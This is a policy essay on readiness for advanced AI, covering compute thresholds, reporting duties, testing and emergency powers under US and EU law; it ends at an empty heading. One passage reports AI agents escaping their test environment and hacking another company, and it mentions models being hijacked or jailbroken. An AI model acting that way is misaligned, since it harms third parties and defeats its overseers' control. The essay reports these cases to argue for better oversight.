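# Policy options for preparing society for advanced AI: monitoring, reporting, testing, emergency powers and resilience

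## What readiness means and what governments cannot see

Governments are weighing what to put in place before artificial intelligence (AI) systems become much more capable. The options include reports on the computing power that AI companies use, tests of new models before release, legal powers to halt a model, and defences that limit the damage if a model does harm. These options belong to a young field. *Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's literature, defines it broadly as the study and shaping of the norms, laws and institutions that affect how people develop and use AI.

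Readiness for advanced AI means a society's ability to see what the technology can do, decide in time, act on the decision, and absorb the harm that still occurs. Different measures build each ability.

| Ability | What it requires | Measures that serve it |
|---|---|---|
| See | Officials know what the most capable models can do and how companies use them | Reports on large training runs and data centres, checks on what data centres run, tests of models, incident reports |
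| Decide | Someone with a mandate weighs that evidence against limits fixed in advance | Published safety plans, independent auditors, a public body with expert staff |
| Act | The law lets a public body change what a developer does | Time-limited orders to suspend or restrict a model |
| Absorb | Networks, hospitals and laboratories keep working, or recover quickly | Stronger defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases |

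Defences of the last kind help no matter who built the model, because they adapt society to AI capabilities instead of changing those capabilities.

Three public bodies appear in most discussions of these measures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does the same for the British government. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models.

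The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed US framework that would require developers to submit models to CAISI before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Officials might therefore see a danger and have no means under the framework to act on it, and an understaffed CAISI might not see the danger at all. Legislators have so far preferred duties close to what companies already do. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, bills imposing such duties became law in US states, while the most demanding bills failed.

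### How developers make and use a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. The developer sets the weights in a training run. Software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this across trillions of fragments. In later stages, the model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding, and the software adjusts the weights to make the outputs that led to correct answers more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

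The arithmetic runs on specialised chips, tens of thousands of them wired together in data centres, which are buildings that supply the power and cooling. "Compute" is the usual word for this computing power. No company can develop or deploy a frontier model without the chips and the buildings, as Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, point out, and this is why so many proposals start from them. Engineers count compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with fractions. The total for a training run is a simple product:

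training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved × duration

Suppose a company runs 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% of peak speed for 5 million seconds (about 58 days). The run uses 10^26 FLOP, the level at which SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, begins to apply.

Inference means running a model after it has been trained. A single answer uses a tiny fraction of the compute that training took, but serving millions of users and running software agents for hours on one task uses a great deal in total. The same chips can often handle both training and inference, so you can't tell which a data centre is doing just by looking at it.

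A company can also use a model long before the public does, and some models never leave the company. Staff use them to write code, design experiments and look for faults in other models. Internal use matters most where AI takes over the research and engineering that produces better AI, known as AI R&D automation. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading companies. At OpenAI, the median researcher, ranked by use of coding agents, made only modest use of them at the start of 2026. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

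### What stays inside the company

Outsiders know about that spending because OpenAI chose to publish the figures, which no rule required. The company also chose the measure. Spending on inference shows how heavily researchers rely on agents, but not how much faster the research goes or how often a person checks the results.

Training compute is easier for outsiders to assess, though they can only estimate it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that, by outside estimates, only a few models exceeded California's threshold at the time, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. The formula above shows why such estimates are rough. An analyst who knew the exact number of chips and length of the run in the example, but could only guess that the chips achieved between 30% and 50% of their peak speed, would get an estimate anywhere from 7.5 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP. That range includes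 the threshold, so the analyst could not tell whether the run crossed it, whereas the developer could check its own logs.

Outsiders can test a model themselves once it is released, as CAISI did with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Carnegie notes that those models fall below California's threshold, yet CAISI's tests indicated that attackers could hijack them, or use prompts to get around their safeguards, far more easily than with comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Before release, the developer controls access, and only the developer knows how the model scored during training, how it behaves with its safeguards switched off, and how far it outperforms the version already on sale.

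Near misses are the hardest incidents for governments to learn about. When a failure harms a third party, the victim can report it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is the best-known of the containment failures that LawAI (2026) lists. If the developer's own controls stop an agent partway, there is no outside victim to report it, and the record of what the agent attempted stays in the company's files.

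*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a 2026 report by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, sorts the missing information into five categories: the science of AI progress, the ability of models to do AI research, how far each company has automated its own research, each company's risk management and incidents, and the documents that set out how a model should behave. US law requires very little public disclosure in the first three. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety plans that cover internal models, but not to publish anything specific to automated research. Under the report's interpretation, neither law would have compelled OpenAI to disclose an incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked other companies.

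Companies used to publish more about their models. The Institute for Progress notes that OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in detail in 2020, and that Google published detailed laws relating compute and data to performance in 2022. It wants companies to share such information again, and argues that the commercial risk is manageable because the leading American and Chinese developers probably already know most of the general science. But it opposes making this disclosure a legal requirement, and would reserve mandates for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and model behaviour documents. This spares companies a heavy reporting burden but leaves some of the best indicators of progress to their discretion. A company can therefore stop publishing when its figures would most worry a government.

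Rapid AI progress makes gaps in governments' knowledge more dangerous. A common measure of progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The Institute for Progress cites a doubling time of about 7 months for software engineering. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), from METR, the research organisation behind the measure, found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, though a correction in March lowered recent values by up to a fifth. Over one year, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 3 and the faster one by about 17. Forecasts also vary widely. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated full automation of AI R&D by 2028, while a simple METR model projects that over 99% of the tasks will be automated by 2032. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, expected the first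 general AI system around the early 2030s. Observers also disagree about whether automation has sped up AI progress yet. Anthropic's benchmarks show a steeper trend since its Mythos models, but the independent group Epoch AI saw no recent acceleration as of August 2026. A reporting law that took two years to come into force could arrive well before full automation or just after it.

### The Metaculus readiness index

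Metaculus has tried to quantify readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work. Its AGI 2030 Readiness Index combines forecasts about the state of the world if AGI arrives in 2030. The questions came out of a workshop in November 2024 at The Curve, a conference on AI. Metaculus' *The Curve* (2024) lists the ten starter questions that Metaculus had prepared, on topics from governance and energy demand to social resilience. Participants then wrote down the three questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before AGI arrived.

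*Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025) describes how the group cut the list to eight. Participants argued over how likely each outcome was, since a question with an obvious answer wastes the oracle's time. They looked for questions that did not overlap, and they disagreed about what readiness meant. Finally, each person distributed ten points, and two topics tied for first. One was laws that require transparency, outside audits and compliance with companies' own safety plans. The other was a public list of AI safety incidents.

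Each question carries a weight. Its size reflects how informative the question is, and its sign records whether a "yes" is good or bad news. The index is the weighted average on a scale from −100 to 100. If forecasters give question *i* a probability pᵢ, and its weight is wᵢ, a formula that fits this description for yes-or-no questions is:

index = 100 × Σ wᵢ(2pᵢ − 1) ÷ Σ |wᵢ|

A question at 50% contributes nothing, and certainty moves the index by the question's full weight.

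In July 2026 Metaculus still listed the index with eight questions, and the forecasts behind it looked bleak. In June 2026 forecasters gave an 11% chance that every frontier AI lab would be collaborating with at least one other on safety research at the start of 2030 (Metaculus, *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier lab*). They put the chance that a frontier model would be released in 2029 without third-party testing for dangerous capabilities at 60% in October 2025 and 75% by June 2026 (sandman, 2025, *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation*). Weighted equally, these two forecasts would average −64, but the index also depends on the other questions and on the weights the workshop chose.

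Metaculus also announced a question on a global treaty to share the benefits of AI. A closely worded question, listed among the related forecasts beside an older question by AABoyles (2020), stood at 0.5% in October 2025. Another forecast also suggests pessimism. In Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment* (2025), forecasters predict what share of specialists will say that the methods for keeping AI systems to their developers' intentions are sufficient. The median fell from about 30% early on to about 20% by June 2026.

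These numbers call for some caution. Only 51 people had forecast on collaboration between labs and 63 on third-party evaluation, and the weights reflect one workshop's judgement, which Hickman invited readers to dispute. The forecasts also focus more on rules and disclosure. None of them concerns a government's power to stop a model, or whether a hospital could keep treating patients during an AI-driven cyberattack.

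### Five questions for judging a measure

A single score cannot tell a legislator which measure to adopt. For that it helps to put the same five questions to each one.

1. What does it reveal or change? A report on training compute sharpens an estimate that analysts can already make, whereas a report on internal use could tell officials something that nobody outside the company knows.
2. Whom does it cover? A duty that begins at 10^26 FLOP misses DeepSeek's models of 2025, and a duty that begins at release misses every model that stays inside a company.
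3. What does it cost? The bill includes public money (the Institute for Progress wants at least $84 million a year for CAISI) as well as staff time, delayed products and exposed trade secrets.
4. How soon could it work? An agency can request voluntary reports within weeks, but Fist and colleagues judge that no technology for verifying the use of AI compute is yet mature.
5. How could it fail or be misused? Developers may report selectively, and an official with the power to halt a model may use it to favour a rival company.

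The Institute for Progress uses a different set of tests for what it calls low-regret policy. A measure should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. It should slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible. It should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. It should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries, and it should not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

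The two sets overlap on coverage, cost and misuse. The institute's criteria go further on fairness to cautious developers, which is easy to overlook in a general question about cost. They do not include speed, although the institute applies them to near-term policies and warns that capabilities could accelerate with little notice. The larger difference is that the institute's criteria screen out measures a government might regret but do not rank the rest. A reporting form that gave officials no new information could satisfy all five criteria. An expensive safeguard that was useful only if automated research became dangerous would fail on cost, however much harm it prevented.

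## Deciding which developers, models and data centres a rule covers

A rule for advanced AI needs a trigger, which is a fact about a model, company or data centre that makes a legal duty apply. Legislators can base the trigger on a compute threshold (an amount of training compute above which the duty applies), the company's size (usually its revenue or AI spending), the model's capabilities, or a data centre's computing capacity. Most American laws and bills now combine training compute with company size.

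*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary. It advises legislators to state the outcome they want before choosing a number, and to keep the ability to change both the metric and the number. LawAI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* proposes judging a definition by how closely it tracks risk, how hard it is to circumvent, how clear it is and how easily officials can change it. No definition does well on all four. One based on training compute is clear but tracks risk loosely, while one based on a capability test tracks risk better but is much harder to write down in advance.

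### The arithmetic of a threshold

For a language model, engineers can estimate training compute from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. One multiplication and one addition happen while the model makes its prediction, and about four more operations happen while the software works out how to adjust the weights. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 4% below 10^26, the most common threshold in American law, and training on another 1.7 trillion tokens would push the model over it. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula counts only those active parameters,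 so a headline figure of two trillion parameters is of little use on its own.

A developer can do this calculation before it starts the run, and can use it to stay just below the threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would make that harder because it counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. In the example, 4 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning would be enough to cross the threshold. The model uses 2 operations per parameter per token to generate its attempts and 6 more to learn from them, so this amounts to about 1.25 trillion tokens of attempts. A developer that counted only the learning step could use about 1.67 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold. The bill's definition doesn't specify which count is right.

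Data-centre thresholds measure computing speed rather than total computation. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set one at 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster in a single data centre. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip at the time, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, so the threshold equals about 100,000 chips. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, and servers, networking and cooling roughly double that, so the site would draw about 140 megawatts. Running at 40% of peak speed, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

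These conversions depend on details that a statute can easily leave out. The H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so 50,000 chips would reach the threshold if the rule counted 8-bit operations. A limit in megawatts would be simpler to check, but it would allow more computing with each generation of chips. If a new chip did twice as much work per watt, a 70-megawatt site would have the same capacity as a 140-megawatt site today. A company that linked two sites of 60,000 H100s each would have stayed below the 2023 threshold at each site, even though their combined capacity exceeded it.

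### Where current laws and proposals draw the line

The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, and each higher tier also carries the duties of those below it (Rep. Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary*). Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework in June with a lower compute threshold than the Act's and a different test for which companies are covered. It has since circulated a draft bill based on the framework, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft leaked in October, and Anthropic has said it will revise parts of it. Illinois's SB 315 was awaiting signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the state laws with a federal draft, the Great American AI Act. By October, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) counted SB 315 among the state laws that a federal act would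 displace.

| Law or proposal | Status | Model or data centre covered | Company test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Over 10^25 FLOP, presumed to pose systemic risk; the Commission can designate others | None |
| US order 14110 (2023) | Revoked January 2025 | Over 10^26 FLOP, or over 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences; clusters above 10^20 FLOP per second | None |
| California SB 53 | In force | Over 10^26 FLOP | Further duties above $500 million annual revenue |
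| New York RAISE Act | Law, effective January 2027 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Above $500 million annual revenue |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed 2026 | Largely as in California | Largely as in California |
| FRONTIER Act, base tier | Bill | Over 10^26 FLOP | None |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | Bill | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI development spending in 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | Bill | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI development spending in 36 months |
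| Anthropic's framework | Company proposal | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million AI revenue or over $1 billion AI research spending a year |
| US order 14409 (2026) | In force, voluntary | Score on a classified cyber benchmark | None |

The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers many more models than the American threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025, while outside estimates that year put only a few above 10^26. According to CSIS, the EU can also designate a smaller model directly if it poses a systemic risk. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions outside the United States and China, and found that none currently has a domestic company above the higher threshold. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere were borderline cases, but both fell below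 10^26 on estimated compute as of 30 July 2026. On those estimates, a French law that copied California's threshold would apply only to foreign models.

Anthropic's framework joins its company tests for revenue and spending with "or", whereas the FRONTIER Act joins them with "and". Anthropic's framework would therefore fully cover a laboratory that spends $1.5 billion a year on research, has never sold anything, and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same laboratory would stay in the base tier however much it spent, because the "large" tier requires more than $50 million in revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the bill for fixing an earlier draft that placed no obligations on a rich laboratory without revenue. Such a laboratory would now have some obligations, but it still would not have to publish a safety framework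 or undergo an annual audit. The same post estimates that roughly five companies would fall in the "very large" tier, whose members must also hire a licensed verifier.

A company test also needs a rule for corporate groups, or a developer could divide its spending among subsidiaries. The FRONTIER Act combines the figures for a developer and its affiliates, but as introduced, its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", so it is unclear whether a directly owned subsidiary counts. Congress could fix this with a short amendment.

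### A classified test of capability

President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), selects models by their cyber capabilities rather than by compute or company size. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination after consulting other officials. Designated models can then undergo voluntary government testing before release, and the order states that it should not be read as a licensing requirement.

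Measuring a model's capabilities indicates danger more directly than counting computing operations, and the result doesn't depend on how the developer built the model. But this benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that could help someone build a pathogen but was poor at hacking. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train their models on the questions, but it also prevents them from working out for themselves whether a model is covered. They have to ask the government, which the order allows them to do while the model is still in development. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or officials write the criteria too narrowly.

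A law that used test results to decide which models must be tested would be circular. Officials can't run a full set of tests on every model, so they need an easily measured signal for choosing which ones to test. Training compute is the obvious candidate.

### Four hard cases

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, giving it much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Training a 30-billion-parameter student on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fiftieth of the American threshold of 10^26. The EU AI Act's recitals also count the compute used to generate synthetic training data. If a 400-billion-parameter teacher generated all 10 trillion tokens, that would add 8 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 9.8 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed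 in June 2025 had a separate clause covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for it cost more than $5 million.

A company test can miss distilled models. The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer's safety framework to apply to each of its frontier models, but a distilled model below 10^26 FLOP is not a frontier model, even when the same company built the original. If an outside firm did the distilling, only a capability test or a power to designate individual models, like the EU's, would cover the distilled model.

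**A model improved by reinforcement learning or longer inference.** The FRONTIER Act counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, which deals with much of the problem of models improved that way but creates another. Suppose a start-up downloads an open model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and fine-tunes it with 10^22. The original run counts, so the result appears to be a frontier model, but the bill does not make clear whether the start-up has "trained" it. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 instead give a provider's duties to anyone whose modification of a model uses more than a third of the original training compute.

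Running a model for longer doesn't change its training compute. Inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so the 400-billion-parameter model uses 8 × 10^15 FLOP for an answer of 10,000 tokens and 8 × 10^18 for an agent's run of 10 million. The model may solve problems in the longer run that it can't solve in a short answer. A capability test will detect this extra ability only if the testers use as much inference as a determined user would. A data centre's capacity limits how much inference it can run. The 100,000-chip site described above could produce about 12 million tokens a second from this model at just 10% of peak, but its capacity alone doesn't show whether anyone is using it that way.

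A test based on revenue alone would cover a bank with $20 billion in revenue that trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP to sort its correspondence. Every combined test in the table would leave the bank out. A compute test can also cover too much, because a company could spend 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on a badly designed model that endangers nobody. California would then count the company's revenue from any business towards its $500 million threshold, whereas Anthropic's framework counts only revenue from AI. Such mistakes waste money and staff time, but they are easier to correct than a missed model. The EU, for example, lets a provider argue that a model above its compute threshold does not pose systemic risk.

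Thresholds based on compute or spending can cover a model before it is released, or if it never is. The FRONTIER Act covers a company as soon as it has "initiated the training" of a frontier model. The EU Act is weaker on unreleased models because it regulates models placed on the market, and its recitals leave out most models that a company uses for purely internal processes. Under the June 2026 order, officials can assess an internal model only if its developer offers it to them. With a data-centre threshold, they would at least know the size of the site, even if it never produced a product.

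### How algorithmic progress wears down a fixed line

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. Published estimates of the gain range from about threefold to about 60-fold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of just under threefold a year. Estimates differ partly because of what they count, as one limited to the main training run will be lower than one that also includes gains from better data and later training.

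If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 ÷ g^t after t years. At 3 times a year, that is 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two, close to the EU's current line. At 60 times a year, it falls below the EU's line in under seven months and reaches 2.8 × 10^22 after two years. The high figure becomes implausible if extended far, since after three years it would imply that a single H100 could train the equivalent of a present-day frontier model in about two weeks. Even the low figure matters, because the 10^26 line was set in the October 2023 order, and at 3 times a year a developer could by December 2026 match a 10^26 model of that time with about a thirtieth of the compute.

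Falling compute prices, by contrast, are a reason to raise the threshold, because they let more companies cross a fixed one with models that are ordinary by the standards of the day. Whether to raise or lower it therefore depends on the purpose of the rule. If legislators want to watch the few models that might do something new, the threshold should rise as the most advanced models use more compute. If they are worried about a fixed danger, such as a model's ability to guide someone through making a pathogen, it should fall as developers need less compute to produce that ability.

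Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but never lower them. The official would have to consider algorithmic efficiency, although efficiency gains are the main reason one might want to lower a threshold. Reviews would happen at least every two years, and a new threshold could not take effect until 180 days after publication. If efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about sixteenfold over those two and a half years. The European Commission can amend its threshold in either direction without new legislation. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions each year from 2027, but they will take effect only if the legislature passes them.

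### Compute, capability or the company

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for using training compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Tests of each model would then determine what precautions it needs. Training compute rises roughly with capability, and so with potential risk. Developers can calculate it before training, and outsiders can verify it to some extent. A compute threshold also spares nearly all smaller developers, who use far less compute. LawAI takes a similar position in its comments and describes capability evaluations as a promising complement.

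In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then at Cohere, objects that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models keep overtaking larger ones from a year or two before. She recommends adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using an index that combines compute with other indicators of risk. Her objection is strong against using compute to decide how dangerous a model is, but weaker against the filter that Heim and Koessler propose, which only has to include the models that most need testing. It still applies to the distilled model, which the filter excludes before anyone tests it.

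Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) makes a broader criticism of training-compute thresholds. If developers gain more from inference than from larger training runs, a model's training compute becomes a weaker guide to what it can do, and its abilities vary with how much a user is willing to spend on a task. Developers can also use long inference to produce better training data for the next model. Counting the compute used to produce that data would partly restore training compute as a guide, but no training threshold can account for what users spend on inference afterwards.

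Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), would focus regulation more on the company than on the model. A developer could be covered if it spends a certain amount each year on AI research and development, or on compute, and the rules would deal largely with its procedures and activities. They would keep some regulation of models and uses. Under this approach, a covered company can't escape the rules by distilling its model, training it differently or keeping it in-house. LawAI accepts that more efficient training, distillation and inference scaling may make compute thresholds obsolete, but for now still prefers them to developer-based thresholds, provided that legislators combine them with other metrics and can update them quickly.

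How much this disagreement matters depends on which duty the rule imposes. Security, whistleblower protection and the supervision of internal use concern how a company works, so a test based on the company's spending suits them well. A spending test also goes out of date less easily, because a company at the frontier has to keep spending even when each model needs less compute. Testing before release concerns a particular model, so it needs a trigger that distinguishes between models, and compute remains the easiest one to apply.

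Neither approach covers a small firm that distils a dangerous model for a few million dollars. To cover such a firm, a regulator needs the power to designate an individual model based on evidence of what it can do, as the EU already can. Anthropic's framework suggests that a capability threshold may become necessary as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. The FRONTIER Act's definition would not let officials add a model below 10^26 FLOP, even after tests had shown it to be dangerous.

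## Reporting training runs, data centres and internal use to government

Under a confidential reporting duty, a developer tells only the government about a model or data centre and does not wait for an answer. For example, a company that plans to start a large training run on 1 May files a form and starts on schedule. If it also has to disclose the information publicly, it posts the form on its website, where rivals, researchers and journalists can read it. If it needs permission, it cannot start until an official agrees.

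A reporting duty can turn into a permission requirement over time. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how this might happen. Companies first notify the government of planned runs. As models become more dangerous, regulators ask for a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as they do for nuclear power plants. Eventually they approve each run in advance, as they do rocket launches. Belfield favours this path, but anyone who opposes licensing could cite it as a reason to resist the initial notification duty. A statute can guarantee that a developer may go ahead once it has filed, though a later legislature could repeal that guarantee.

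### The 2023 order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from AI companies (Federal Register, 2023). The order took its legal authority from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct industry to support national defence. The act also lets the president demand reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. Commerce already used this power to survey industries that matter to the military.

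The duties fell on developers and on owners of large computing clusters. A developer that was training a model above the threshold, or showed an intention to, had to report its current and planned training and how it protected that training from attack. It had to state who owned and held the model's weights and how it secured them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what it had done in response. Until the government issued testing guidance, these had to include the results of any tests the developer had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

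Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the order never required companies to run specific evaluations or report the emergence of particular capabilities. A developer that had not tested whether its model could help make a biological weapon therefore had no such results to report.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This covered companies that rent out chips but don't train models themselves. A separate part of section 4.2 relied on emergency economic powers and directed Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers.

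Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said it required companies to tell the government whenever they trained a new large language model and to share the safety data. According to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and other tech giants will have warn US government*, she did not say what the government might do with the information. A White House fact sheet confirmed that agencies had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* notes that major developers and compute providers had sent initial responses by September.

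The law therefore produced at least one round of reports. It is much harder to tell whether they were useful, because the act prohibits publishing them unless the president finds that withholding the information is contrary to the national defence. In *AI disclosures*, Holmes (2024) describes filing a freedom of information request for the companies' reports.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

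The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then proposed a permanent reporting routine (Federal Register, 2024). A company would have to email BIS each quarter if it had carried out a training run or acquired a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to within six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and 7 days to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

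The rule dropped the 2023 order's requirement that a cluster be in a single data centre, and raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The two linked sites of 60,000 H100 chips in the previous section would therefore count as one cluster if the connection between them were fast enough. The rule specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, but did not specify whether to measure a chip's speed on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

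Under quarterly reporting, a company can finish training a large model before it has to tell the government about the run. Suppose a company files on 15 April with nothing planned, decides on 20 April to train a large model, and starts on 1 May. The run ends on 28 June, but the company does not have to report it until 15 July. BIS then sends its questions, and the answers may not arrive until the middle of August, by which time staff could have been using the model for six weeks. Requiring an extra notice within a few days of the decision to train would remove most of this delay.

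The rule never went beyond a proposal. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, listed it as unfinished in November 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, order 14148, which President Trump signed on 20 January 2025, rescinded the 2023 order. That removed the instruction the rule was meant to carry out.

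Critics had also questioned the legal basis. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that the order stretched the Defense Production Act beyond its purpose, since earlier presidents had used the act for specific shortages and production crises. BIS replied in the rule that the armed forces would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know who was building them, how reliable they were and how well companies protected them. That argument is reasonable for a survey of what industry can supply, but weaker as a basis for permanent AI oversight. The next president could also end the system by revoking the order, as happened in January 2025. A statute written for AI would fix both problems.

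### Notifying the European Commission

The EU's AI Act has imposed an equivalent duty since August 2025. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the act's recitals, a provider can know this before the run ends because training takes so much planning. The company in the example above would know on 20 April that its run would cross the threshold. If it intended to sell the model in Europe, it would have to notify the Commission by 4 May, whereas its first notice under the American proposal was due on 15 July.

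The European notice contains less, however. The provider must send the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, in practice mainly an estimate of training compute, and can use the notice to argue for an exemption. It need not describe its other planned runs, its clusters or how it protects the weights. The Commission can get some of this through other duties, such as the technical documentation that providers must supply on request, but the AI Act has no counterpart to the American report on clusters.

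The act requires the Commission to keep the contents of notices confidential and to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk. The list can show which models the Commission has classified, but not what providers reported or when. Epoch AI's count of models above the threshold can't be used as a count of notices, because all the models it had identified by June 2025 predate the duty to notify, and providers of models already on the European market have until August 2027 to comply.

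### One bill for developers, chip sellers and cloud companies

In December 2024, between Trump's election and inauguration, five U.S. senators led by Mitt Romney tried to make reporting a legal requirement. Their bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department with an authorised budget of $50 million. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later, but it is still worth studying because it covered the whole supply chain.

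Developers would have reported on their red-team testing and cybersecurity, and owners of large data centres would have registered each site. Cloud companies and sellers of advanced chips would have had to identify foreign customers, their beneficial owners and where they would use the product, and report to the Office on how they applied these standards. An official who suspected that a developer was hiding a training run could in principle have compared its reports with its compute suppliers' records. But the customer checks applied only to foreigners, so they would have produced no record of an American start-up that rented 50,000 chips.

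S. 5616 also went beyond reporting. A developer would have had to evaluate its model for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks before deployment and submit the results. The Office could then have taken up to 90 days to review the model and could have prohibited its deployment. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison, and other violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day. Combining these powers with the reporting duties gave the reports a clear use, but a senator who wanted a register of data centres without a licensing office could not have voted for the register alone.

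The bill was weakest on internal use. It defined deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so a company could have used a model for its own research without any review. A covered model also had to be "accessible to users in the United States", and the bill did not specify whether the developer's own employees counted as users.

### What a data-centre register would record

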